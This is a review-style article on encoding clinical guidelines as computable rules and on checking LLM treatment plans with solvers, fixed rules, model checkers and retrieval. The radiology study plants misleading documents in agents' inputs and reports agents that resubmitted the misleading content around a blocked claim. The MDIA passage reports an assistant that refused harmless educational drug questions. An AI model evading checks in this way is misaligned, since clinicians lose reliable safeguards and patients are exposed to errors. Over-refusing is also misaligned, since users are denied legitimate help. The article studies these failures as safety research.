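Hospitals also had difficulty sharing rules. Arden had no standard way to request a patient's data, so each hospital wrote its own database queries inside curly braces. A second hospital could reuse the logic but had to rewrite the queries. People in the field call this the "curly braces problem".

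PROforma, a later language, represents care as a network of tasks over time. These tasks include requests for information, choices between options made by weighing arguments, and instructions for a clinician to act. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, used it to encode a British guideline on high blood pressure for a system in six community pharmacies. The team found ambiguities in the guideline that needed further clinical input. PROforma could express all the reasoning they needed, but it was awkward to read in discussions with clinicians. They first drew the guideline as ordinary flow diagrams and then translated those into PROforma, which added a step where the meaning could change.

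Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is the main current standard. *A Comparison of Arden Syntax and Clinical Quality Language* (Soares, Jenders and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the HITECH Act, a US law that paid clinicians to use electronic records. HL7, the standards body behind CQL, set out to give hospitals a common form of clinical logic that is "at once verifiable, computable" (*Clinical Quality Language Release 1 STU 3 (1.3)*). Unlike Arden Syntax, CQL works with standard patient data formats and medical vocabularies, which partly solves the curly braces problem.

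CQL still can't read free text. In *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026) had a language model answer CQL's yes-or-no questions about clinical notes and left the rest of the logic unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 93 of 100 test statements, and a smaller model was right on 72.

All these languages require someone to write the rules. Xie and Du call the translation of clinical prose into CQL a "labor-intensive bottleneck" because it takes people who understand medicine, logic and medical coding systems.

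Language models have made it much easier to draft rules. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used them to turn 841 American guideline documents into 2,793 small Python functions that take a patient's details and return a recommendation. The functions were for generating training questions, not for checking plans. Much of the quality control was also automatic, so we can't tell from the number of functions how many are correct.

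*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) also applies the rules to patients. A language model translates a guideline into a logic program, then reads a description of the patient and extracts only the facts the program uses. A solver called Clingo works out the recommendations, and a clinician can trace each one to a rule.

### Twelve guidelines on one class of drug

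Xie and Du tested whether machine-written rules are good enough to find conflicts between guidelines. They collected 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Doctors also prescribe these drugs for heart failure and chronic kidney disease, so specialists in several fields have written advice on them. These specialists focus on different risks, such as low blood pressure for heart specialists and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, for diabetes specialists. The advice has also changed over time. Older guidelines often ruled the drugs out at an eGFR below 30, while newer ones lowered the limit to 25 or 20, or dropped it for some uses.

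The pipeline first selects the recommendations on drug treatment and groups those with similar wording. DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, then uses three stages to translate each recommendation, such as the advice to avoid metformin in patients with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR below 45.

1. Terms. The model matches "metformin", "type 2 diabetes" and "eGFR" to codes in standard medical vocabularies, so that different names for the same thing get the same code.

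2. Predicates. A term such as "type 2 diabetes" is neither true nor false, so the model turns it into a statement that is one or the other for a given patient, such as "has type 2 diabetes" or "eGFR < 45".

3. Rules. The model joins the predicates into a condition and attaches an action from a fixed list. The list distinguishes "avoid" from "contraindicate", and "consider" from "recommend".

Z3 compares the rules in pairs, starting with their conditions. To check whether everyone covered by "eGFR < 30" is also covered by "eGFR < 45", it searches for a patient who meets the first condition but not the second. No such patient can exist, so the first group lies inside the second. The program then compares the actions. One of the rules may be redundant if the actions are the same, and if they differ, the pair falls into one of three types.

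| Type of conflict | Patients the two rules cover | Example | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same patients | eGFR below 15 or on dialysis: one rule continues the SGLT2 inhibitor, the other stops it | 37 |
| Implication | One group inside the other | Metformin is contraindicated below an eGFR of 30, but only "avoid" below 45 | 115 |
| Local | Two groups that partly overlap | One rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease, the other forbids it in symptomatic low blood pressure | 2,442 |

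A local conflict between two rules appears only when both apply to the same patient. For example, a man with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 35 may also have blood pressure low enough to make him dizzy. The kidney rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor to protect his kidneys, but the blood pressure rule forbids it. A patient with only one of these problems would meet only one of the rules, so guideline panels could easily miss the conflict.

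Some of these pairs are less alarming than the word "conflict" suggests. A plan that leaves out metformin satisfies both metformin rules, which differ only in how strongly they discourage the drug. Many clinicians would probably treat the blood pressure rule as an exception to the kidney rule and withhold the drug. (How a verifier should handle guidelines that really do disagree is a separate problem.)

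Counting pairs also inflates the total. If 50 rules recommend a drug and 50 forbid it in overlapping groups of patients, they produce 2,500 local conflicts. The 2,442 pairs could come from a fairly small number of warnings.

### The solver against language models alone

Xie and Du then built a test set of 226 pairs of rules, made up of 97 conflicts, 69 redundancies and 60 unrelated pairs. They ran their pipeline without human corrections, and four language models judged the same pairs without a solver. These are the results for conflicts.

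| System | Conflicts found | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Du's pipeline | 89.8% | 82.6% | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 75.0% | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.4% | 50.0% | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.3% | 75.0% | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.2% | 72.7% | 0.148 |

The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3.1, because the pipeline uses the same model for its translations. On its own, the model found about one conflict in 12. The pipeline, in which the model only translated the rules and Z3 compared them, found about nine in ten. This is strong evidence that dividing the work between the model and the solver helped, at least with this model.

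The solver helped less with redundant pairs, where the pipeline's F1 was 0.729 and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 0.616. Redundant rules tend to have similar wording, which language models are good at spotting. All the language models did worse when the researchers added up to eight unrelated rules to the prompt. A verifier that puts retrieved passages into a prompt would have the same problem, since searches often return irrelevant text.

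The language models' low scores may be partly due to how a conflict was defined. The models tended to label the conflicts they missed as related or neutral, and a person could reasonably do the same with a recommendation and its exception. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best current models.

### One rule in five was wrong

One of the paper's authors, an expert in both medicine and data science, checked 565 of the machine-written rules against the guidelines. A rule passed only if its conditions and action exactly matched the meaning of the original, and 80.1% passed. Xie and Du sorted the errors into four kinds.

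| Kind of error | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | 63 | A recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes no longer requires the patient to have diabetes |
| Wrong drug or term | 23 | The model confuses one SGLT2 inhibitor with another |
| Distorted condition | 14 | The model omits an exclusion or reverses a "less than" sign |
| Wrong action | 9 | "Should be considered" becomes "recommend" |

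(These add up to 109, although the paper reports 111 errors.)

In a plan check, a prohibition that has lost its context would raise false alarms for patients it was never meant to cover. A reversed sign is worse. If the metformin rule read "eGFR > 30", Z3 would pass the plan for the woman with an eGFR of 25 every time. Developers can look for mistranslated rules before using them, but the solver can't detect when a consistent formula misstates the guideline.

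The pipeline found 90% of conflicts even though a fifth of its rules were wrong, which is a little surprising. If errors were independent and an error in either rule made the pipeline miss the conflict, it would have found only about 64% (0.801 × 0.801). It probably did better because many errors don't affect the comparison. For example, if two conflicting rules both lose the condition "has type 2 diabetes", they still conflict.

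The other likely explanation is how the researchers built the test set. They took pairs from the pipeline's own output, and clinical experts then corrected the mistakes. Conflicts that the pipeline missed completely had little chance of being included, so the 89.8% is probably too high. The selection matters less for GPT-5, which still missed about 79 of the 97 conflicts the experts accepted. In a fairer test, clinicians would search the guidelines for conflicts without seeing the pipeline's results.

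Xie and Du put the share of local conflicts at 90.6% in their abstract, but the counts in the paper work out to 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594), or 91.6% if redundant pairs are included. The discrepancy is small, and local conflicts are by far the largest group on any of these figures.

They matter most to patients with several diseases but make up only 20 of the 97 conflicts in the test set, because the researchers kept the rare types and sampled the common ones. The F1 of 0.861 therefore depends mostly on intrinsic and implication conflicts.

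The study compares guidelines with each other, so it doesn't measure how well a solver checks treatment plans. The logic extends easily to plans, since a plan can be written as one more rule that allows a particular drug for a single patient. The guideline rules would still have the same error rate, and checking a plan also requires patient facts, which this study didn't have to extract.

### Fixed rules inside a treatment planner

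MedDEx, which Lu and colleagues described in October 2026, writes treatment plans from patient records in three stages. First, a language model reads the record and fills in the values used in the guideline. Fixed rules then follow the guideline's decision tree to a treatment pathway, and the model writes a plan within that pathway. The second stage doesn't require a solver like Z3, because once the conditions have values, the program only has to follow the branches.

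MedDEx uses fixed rules to choose the pathway before the model writes the plan, which prevents some errors instead of catching them. It doesn't test the finished text, so it isn't a verifier, but it is still useful evidence on whether fixed rules apply a guideline better than a model does.

Two AI coding assistants, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the rule code. The researchers checked it against the source material and froze it before the tests. They then compared MedDEx with six methods in which a language model applies the guideline itself. In some of these, several copies of the model discuss each case. Every method had the same guideline knowledge. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 patient cases covering 440 guidelines, and MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions.

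| Test and language model | MedDEx | Best method without fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 83.7% |
| MEGA-CDP, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| MedGUIDE, Qwen3-8B | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| MedGUIDE, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 68.9% |

The MEGA-CDP figures measure how closely the conclusions agreed with the reference answers. The gain is large, but the test suits MedDEx well because MedDEx takes its rules from the decision trees released with the cases. If the model reads the record correctly, following the tree should lead to the reference answer.

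On MedGUIDE, the rules hardly improved accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that the rules can leave several answers open, and the model then has to choose between them. But with Qwen3-8B, MedDEx called the model only twice per question, while its closest competitor, which simulates a panel of specialists, called it about 21 times.

A third test used 1,000 real lung cancer cases, with the treating doctors' plans as the reference. In one experiment, the researchers gave the fixed rules and a language model identical patient facts, including the correct cancer stage, and used each to choose one of nine treatment situations. The rules matched the situation in the doctor's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 59.5% when its prompt contained the guideline's own entry rules. Asking it to reason step by step lowered this slightly to 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples lowered it to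 35.4%. This is the study's cleanest evidence for fixed rules, because errors in reading patient records could not have caused the difference.

The fixed rules did much worse with poor patient facts. They matched the doctor's plan in 67.0% of cases when a model extracted the facts into a structured form, but the same rules matched in 24.7% when the input was a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage.

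MedDEx calculates a lung cancer's stage with fixed rules, but the evidence still comes from a language model, so the stage can be wrong. The stage has three parts: the size and reach of the tumour, the lymph nodes involved, and whether the cancer has spread further. In the English cases with Qwen2.5-7B, MedDEx got these right 52%, 71% and 67% of the time, and got all three right in only 26.9% of cases. That was much better than the 8.1% when the model also chose the stage itself, but a stage that is wrong for nearly three patients in four is not a safe basis for treatment.

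The separate stages make mistakes easier to locate. In one case, the patient had already had surgery, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. Another system that used fixed rules overlooked the lymph node but still recommended the same drug as the doctor. Someone reading only the plan might not have noticed the mistake, but the recorded stage showed it clearly.

Lu and colleagues tested only language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules but weren't included in the comparison. A stronger model would probably follow a written guideline more reliably, so the 20-point gap between the rules and the model could shrink a lot. It would also extract patient facts more accurately, which would help the fixed rules too.

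## The case for rules written by clinicians, with a clinician deciding

A guideline library contains thousands of recommendations, but far fewer rules whose violation could kill a patient. Supporters of the third position think clinicians should write those few rules by hand. A hospital committee could read a dozen rules in full, whereas Xie and Du's expert had 565 to check. Supporters also want software to inform clinicians, not overrule them, partly because many contraindications are relative and somebody has to weigh them for each patient.

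These are separate ideas. A hospital could let clinicians' rules block plans automatically, or show clinicians warnings that a language model wrote.

The number of rules depends on the task. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a medical assistant with a table of about a dozen entries, mostly dangerous combinations such as isotretinoin in pregnancy. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-Acu*, encoded more than 1,200 prohibitions for acupuncture alone.

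### Sixteen questions and four checks

The guardrail from Lyu and colleagues reviews a mental-health chatbot's replies before the user sees them. It applies four checks.

| Check | When it objects |
|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The message signals a crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 (the US crisis line) nor 911 |
| Referral | The person's distress or impairment is at least moderate, or there is a crisis signal, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional |
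| Medication | The reply names a drug and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation concerns self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or approves of the behaviour |

The language model answers sixteen factual questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the reply names a medication and whether it gives a dose. A text search replaces the model's answer to one question, whether the reply contains 988 or 911. If a reply told someone to take 50 mg of a named antidepressant, the answers about the drug and the dose would both be "yes", and the fixed rule for the medication check would block the reply. The guardrail records which check the reply failed and which answers that check used.

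The research team drafted the checks from published guidelines, and the two trainee psychologists then corrected them. Rating sample messages helped them find gaps. One message raised the question of whether "harm to self" includes self-injury without suicidal intent. One clinician decided in writing that it does, but that disordered eating does not count. The team added this to the crisis check and used Z3 to prove that the exception holds.

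Z3 proves seven such properties and can repeat the proofs within seconds of an edit. A separate program runs through all 393,216 valid combinations of answers to confirm, for example, that a reply passes only when no check flags it. This protects against an edit to one rule that breaks another without anyone noticing. Z3 isn't used when the guardrail reviews a reply, and its proofs don't show whether the clinicians chose the right rules. The two clinicians often disagreed. Their kappa on whether the crisis check was relevant to a message was 0.59, and for 52 of the 94 messages the team used the more experienced clinician's labels to settle differences.

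Lyu and colleagues compared the guardrail with an LLM judge that read the same rules and gave the verdicts itself. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, but they reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations.

| Result | Guardrail | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number when the reply already had one | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crisis violations | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
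| Blocked replies in conversations sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The judge's mistakes in the first row are odd, because it misapplied the rule even though the same model found a recognised crisis resource in 54 of those 55 replies when the researchers asked it only whether one was present. This is a good argument for asking a model for facts and leaving the verdict to fixed rules, although the guardrail also had a text search and the judge did not.

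The guardrail did worse on false alarms. Its policy of assuming the worst about unknown facts explains little of this, since dropping the policy would have changed only two of the 294 outcomes. The more likely cause is that the model identified crisis signals too readily when it answered the questions.

The policy mattered much more in a second test, on 500 borderline health questions. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions for the model, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Applying the new rules to the old answers changed only one outcome. Most of the increase came from a narrower definition of acute distress, which led the model to leave the distress question undetermined in 56 conversations. The guardrail treated all 56 as crises and blocked them. Rewording a question therefore did far more damage than editing a rule, and Z3 doesn't test the wording of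 questions.

Only 11% of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Most of the others received an extra line suggesting professional help. The clinicians chose to keep the cautious policy after seeing its drawbacks, but Lyu and colleagues say the guardrail is not ready for users.

### Adding a model to hand-written rules

Fixed rules and a model checker can also work in sequence. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested this on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools. The agents wrote summaries of findings, drafts for tumour boards and follow-up records. These are not treatment plans, but an error in one, such as recording a collapsed lung on the wrong side, could lead directly to the wrong treatment.

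Three radiologists revised and approved 48 invented cases. For 43 of them, the researchers also made a version in which one document contained a plausible but misleading statement. Six agents each worked through all 91 versions at three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs. The first level had only basic system checks, such as access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules that checked, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right patient. The third added a language model that compared each proposed entry with the available documents. A separate program scored the results against the radiologists' reference answers.

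| Protection | Runs with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 19.4% | None made |
| Basic checks and fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 |
| Basic checks, fixed rules and model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 |

Together, the rules and the model checker removed about a third of the serious errors. The rules lowered the error rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase. Adding the model lowered it by a further 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.3. No group in the study used the model checker without the rules, so the study can't show which works better alone or whether the rules still help when a model is also checking.

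The rules worked well on record-keeping errors. In one case, an agent summarised a scan showing a blood clot in the lung, which nobody had yet reported to the treating doctor. Its summary listed another finding as already communicated, citing a report on a different examination. A rule blocked the entry because the report didn't belong to the scan, and the agent then removed the statement and asked someone to report the clot.

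A rule that checks where a statement came from doesn't check whether it is true. With both safeguards on, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading document still ended in a serious error, usually after the agent had opened the document and accepted its content as true. The researchers tried a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in two of the agents, and serious errors did not fall. It blocked about half as many actions as the original checker, and a similar share of its blocks were justified.

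Careless rule-writing also caused many of the false alarms. The fixed rules made 125 unnecessary blocks, 63 of them from a single rule that rejected any claim about status that nobody had written a check for. A hospital that writes its own rules would need to watch for defaults like this.

### Warn, rewrite or veto

A verifier can attach a warning to a plan, send the plan back for rewriting, or veto it. DIASENTINEL only attaches warnings, so a false alarm just takes the physician a little time to read. But a correct warning has no effect if the physician ignores it.

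Letting the model rewrite blocked text also makes false alarms less harmful. In Eminovic and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the share of tasks completed correctly didn't detectably fall, because the agents received a reason and could try again. However, a model may fix the sentence that failed and keep the underlying mistake. Of 170 runs with at least one justified block, 41 still ended with a serious error. In some of these, the agent deleted the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content around it.

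CORE-Acu runs its check as a loop that combines rewriting with a veto. Xu and colleagues store the prohibitions as links in a database, such as one between pregnancy and Hegu, an acupuncture point that practitioners traditionally avoid during pregnancy because they associate it with contractions.

1. A program extracts the patient's conditions from the case.
2. A language model proposes a treatment, and the program extracts the acupuncture points.
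3. The program looks for a prohibited link between a condition and a point, or between two points.
4. If it finds one, it sends the broken rule back to the model, which tries again.
5. After five failed attempts, the system withholds the treatment and requests human confirmation.

In 1,000 test cases, CORE-Acu's output never broke a rule, while GPT-4o's broke one in 8.5% of cases. But Xu and colleagues scored the output with the same rules that the loop enforces, so the loop blocked any treatment that broke one before it could be counted. If the program failed to notice that a patient was pregnant, both the veto and the score would miss the error. The result shows that the loop works as intended, but it doesn't show how often the treatments were unsafe.

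A veto does the most harm when it is wrong, and MDIA shows how easily a veto can be wrong. Cruz and Rey-Blanco designed their table to stop the assistant from producing dangerous documents. For example, a user might ask it to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for fever. Loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with a fever, so the assistant should either refuse or add a warning in the leaflet's language.

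When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied this check to every type of task, their assistant's score on 50 samples from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of clinicians' questions, fell by 13.8 percentage points. The assistant had started refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. With only 50 samples, chance may account for part of the drop, but the refusals were a real fault. Cruz and Rey-Blanco fixed it by limiting the check to documents that tell someone what to take, such as prescriptions and discharge instructions, and left the table of dangerous combinations unchanged.

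A veto therefore makes sense only for rules with almost no exceptions, applied to output that could reach a patient as treatment. Clinicians are sometimes justified in overriding even a contraindication, so a hospital that uses vetoes needs to let a clinician lift one quickly.

### When most flags are wrong

False alarms are the main objection to relying on a clinician to read the flags. Suppose 2% of plans are unsafe, and a verifier catches 97% of them but also flags 10% of acceptable plans. (The last two rates come from a benchmark called MedGuardBench.) In 1,000 plans, the verifier would catch about 19 of the 20 unsafe plans and wrongly flag 98 acceptable ones.

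| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 19.4 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Acceptable plans | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117.4 | 882.6 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

19.4 / (19.4 + 98) = 0.165

or about one in six. The verifier sounds excellent, and in one sense it is, since only about one in 1,500 of the plans it passes is unsafe. But a clinician who reads its flags will find that five out of six are wrong, simply because there are 49 acceptable plans for every unsafe one. To make half of the flags right, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2% without losing any catches.

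Even with 97% of unsafe plans flagged, the number stopped depends on how clinicians respond. If tired clinicians dismissed half of the correct flags along with the wrong ones, the hospital would stop fewer than ten of the 20 unsafe plans.

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing software published before mid-2019. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, most commonly because they would monitor the patient or because the patient had tolerated the drug before.

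Many of these overrides were sensible. Reviewers usually approved of overridden allergy alerts, which suggests that the software was raising too many of them. Overrides of kidney alerts, the kind that would catch the metformin error, are more worrying. In the studies that reported kidney alerts separately, clinicians overrode 74% to 97% of them, and reviewers considered between 12% and 87.5% of those overrides appropriate. (The review's summary gives the low end as 27%, but one study in its table found 12%.) In all five studies that looked at harm, inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm from drugs.

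All of this concerns older rule-based software. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer figure from a trial at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to review the notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Staff could ignore any signal. Most were clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe independently.

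An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in about 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They dismissed advice outright much less often than clinicians in the older studies, though those studies generally didn't count partial compliance. The panel considered the clinical officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so officers often acted on too little of the advice even when it was good.

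### How well clinicians filter a model's advice

Earlier evidence from the same clinic network favours giving clinicians advice and letting them decide. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by the clinics' operator and OpenAI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

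In the later trial, which randomised 103 clinical officers, experts also rated treatment plans as appropriate more often when the clinical officer had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The estimate adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

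These results show that advice can improve plans on average. A clinician who has the final say must also be able to reject bad advice, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier version of AI Consult in 16 clinics of the same network. This version gave advice when a clinician pressed a button, and it worked without retrieved guidelines. Trained physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, comparing the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

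The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. They judged that the clinician had adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, a total of 67 (58%). The paper contrasts this with beneficial advice, which clinicians followed in only 22% of cases. On these figures, clinicians filtered the advice worse than random selection would have, since they followed a larger share of the harmful advice than of the beneficial advice.

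The contrast may be less stark than it looks. The researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that many were judgement calls and most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changes nothing after such an endorsement would count as adopting harmful advice, while one who changes nothing after good advice counts as ignoring it. If clinicians mostly stick with their first plan, this alone would produce a gap in the direction the study found. One reviewer also raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

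This explanation is only partly reassuring for anyone building a verifier. A verifier that misses an unsafe plan endorses a mistake already in it. If clinicians tend to keep their plans anyway, a pass gives them one less reason to look again.

Even pharmacists, who check prescriptions for a living, can miss many medication errors. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), six hospital pharmacists reviewed 40 invented cases containing 91 errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model now several generations old. They identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. The improvement is sizeable, but with so few pharmacists and cases, the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant.

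For errors that could cause serious harm, the model caught 52% alone, and pharmacists with the model caught 66%. Ong and colleagues say this was 1.5 times the rate for pharmacists alone, which implies about 44%. If the pharmacist and the model made their mistakes independently, and the pair caught everything that either would have caught alone, they would have found

1 − (0.48 × 0.56) = 0.73

or 73% of the serious errors. The actual figure was somewhat lower. Some errors were probably hard for both, and pharmacists may also have rejected correct flags or searched less thoroughly once they had the model's list.

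The pharmacists identified 52% of dosing errors alone but only 43% with the model's help, though the drop could be chance in a study this small. If the drop is real, some pharmacists who would have caught a wrong dose by themselves missed it after reading the model's review. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had no curated or current dosing guidelines, and they compare the result with a study in which wrong AI predictions lowered radiologists' performance.

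## Does retrieval find the rule that forbids the plan?

A verifier can check a plan only against the rules that the search retrieves. If the search misses the metformin rule, the plan for the woman with an eGFR of 25 passes, and no later step can correct the error.

The three positions depend on retrieval to different degrees. A program can check every plan against every entry in Cruz and Rey-Blanco's table of a dozen dangerous combinations, so it needs no search. A solver can also load all the rules already translated for it. These two approaches miss only the rules that nobody wrote or translated. A language model that reads guidelines as prose depends on the search to find the relevant rule.

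### How a search finds metformin and misses the rule

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. One common formula for the extra weight on rare words is

weight = ln(passages in the collection / passages containing the word)

Keyword search gives rarer words more weight. In a collection of 10,000 passages, "metformin" gets a weight of 4.6 if 100 passages contain it, while "patient" gets 0.2 if 8,000 do. Keyword search is therefore good at finding drug names, but it doesn't match "renal impairment" with "poor kidney function".

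Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, handles synonyms well. However, it can represent "metformin is recommended in kidney disease" and "metformin is contraindicated in kidney disease" with very similar lists of numbers, because both sentences are about the same things.

Both methods measure whether a passage is on the same topic as the query, which is a poor guide to whether it permits or forbids the plan. Suppose the verifier searches for "metformin for type 2 diabetes". The closest matches will be the many passages that recommend the drug for that condition. The prohibition may be in a section on kidney disease or in the drug label. If it reads "do not use if eGFR is below 30" and only the heading above it names the drug, splitting the document into passages can separate the rule from its heading, leaving a passage that contains neither "metformin" nor "diabetes". If the search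 returns five passages, all five could easily be recommendations.

Medical writing makes this worse because it contains more about what drugs treat than about who shouldn't take them. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compares how often text records the indications and the contraindications of the same 574 drugs. Larger language models don't make up for the gap, since scaling up raised accuracy by 18.3 percentage points on indications but only 5.0 on contraindications.

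A better method is to search for each drug together with each of the patient's conditions. For this woman, one query would be "metformin and chronic kidney disease". Another would be "metformin and severe kidney impairment", provided that a program first turns her eGFR of 25 into words, since the number 25 doesn't appear in a rule about values below 30. Pregnancy, age and allergies would count as conditions too, and each pair of drugs needs its own query. A patient with six drugs and eight conditions would need

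(6 × 8) + (6 × 5) / 2 = 63 searches

A computer can run these searches quickly. But at five passages per search, the judge may have to read as many as 315 passages, and each one could cause a false alarm.

### Searching by drug and condition

In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar question under very favourable conditions. They used a public Korean database of prescribing restrictions and wrote 300 questions, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a particular tablet. Each question named a drug together with pregnancy, childhood or a second drug. About half of the answers were "contraindicated", and the collection contained the rule behind each of those. It held only contraindications, so retrieval could not return recommendations in their place.

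The system combined keyword and embedding search, reordered the results and passed the best ones to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model. Without the search, the model was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Bang and colleagues sorted the model's results with the search into several groups.

| Result | Pregnancy | Children | Drug pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindication caught, with the rule as evidence | 44 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
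| Missed contraindication | 5 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Unsupported verdict: "contraindicated" with no rule behind it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong retrieval: a rule that doesn't apply to this safe drug | 3 | 4 | 5 |

(The counts for drug pairs add up to 102 instead of 100, and the paper's abstract and results give different accuracies, so small differences in the table mean little.)

The serious errors occur when the system misses a rule. In the drug-pair questions, it found no rule and answered "not contraindicated" 66 times, and 21 of those answers were wrong. That is nearly one in three, compared with about one in ten for the pregnancy questions. The proportion would be lower in a hospital, where far fewer than half of drug pairs are contraindicated, but a pharmacist would have no way to tell which answers were wrong.

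Bang and colleagues blame the search for most of the missed pairs. The search probably missed them because a query with two drug names also resembles every entry that pairs either drug with something else. The database was already a set of tables, so a program that converted brand names to ingredients and looked up the exact pair should have found every listed pair. Searching the entries as text made an easy problem harder. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* likewise recommends sending safety questions to structured databases and regulatory documents.

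A language model can turn much of a guideline's content into a table. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for clinical trials, whose entry criteria resemble the conditions in a guideline rule. A language model translates each trial's criteria into logical conditions in advance, and a database then compares a patient's facts with the conditions of every trial. The system leaves out any condition it can't add to the database without risking the exclusion of a suitable trial, so the search tends to return too many trials instead of too few. On one benchmark, it found 92% to 94% of the suitable trials and searched 3,621 trials in 146 milliseconds per patient.

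A verifier could look up rules the same way. It would keep every rule that concerns a drug in the plan unless the patient's record clearly shows it doesn't apply, and leave the final decision to the judge. SATIR also uses a medical vocabulary that records which terms are types of other terms. With a similar vocabulary for drugs, a search on ibuprofen would also find rules about anti-inflammatory painkillers. But Zhou and colleagues tested only trial matching, and missing 6% to 8% of contraindications would be much worse than missing the same share of trials.

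### Searching for disagreement

Another approach is to search directly for text that contradicts the plan. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tried this on research abstracts while preparing for a competition run by TREC, a long-standing series of tests for search systems. They used 188 scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts, which supported 124 of the claims and contradicted 64.

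They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

MRR = average over all claims of 1 / (position of the first correct result)

A claim scores 1 if the first result is correct, 0.5 if the first correct result comes second, and 0 if no result is correct. The scores depend on both the search and the classifier that labels the results.

| Method | MRR, supporting evidence | MRR, contradicting evidence |
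|---|---|---|
| Embedding search with 25 rewritten queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |
| Embedding search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |

The score of 0.023 is close to total failure. A method would get that score on 64 claims if it ranked a contradicting abstract first for one claim and second for another, and found none for the other 62. The same method was nearly perfect at finding support, so a developer who tested only for support would have chosen the worst method for finding contradictions.

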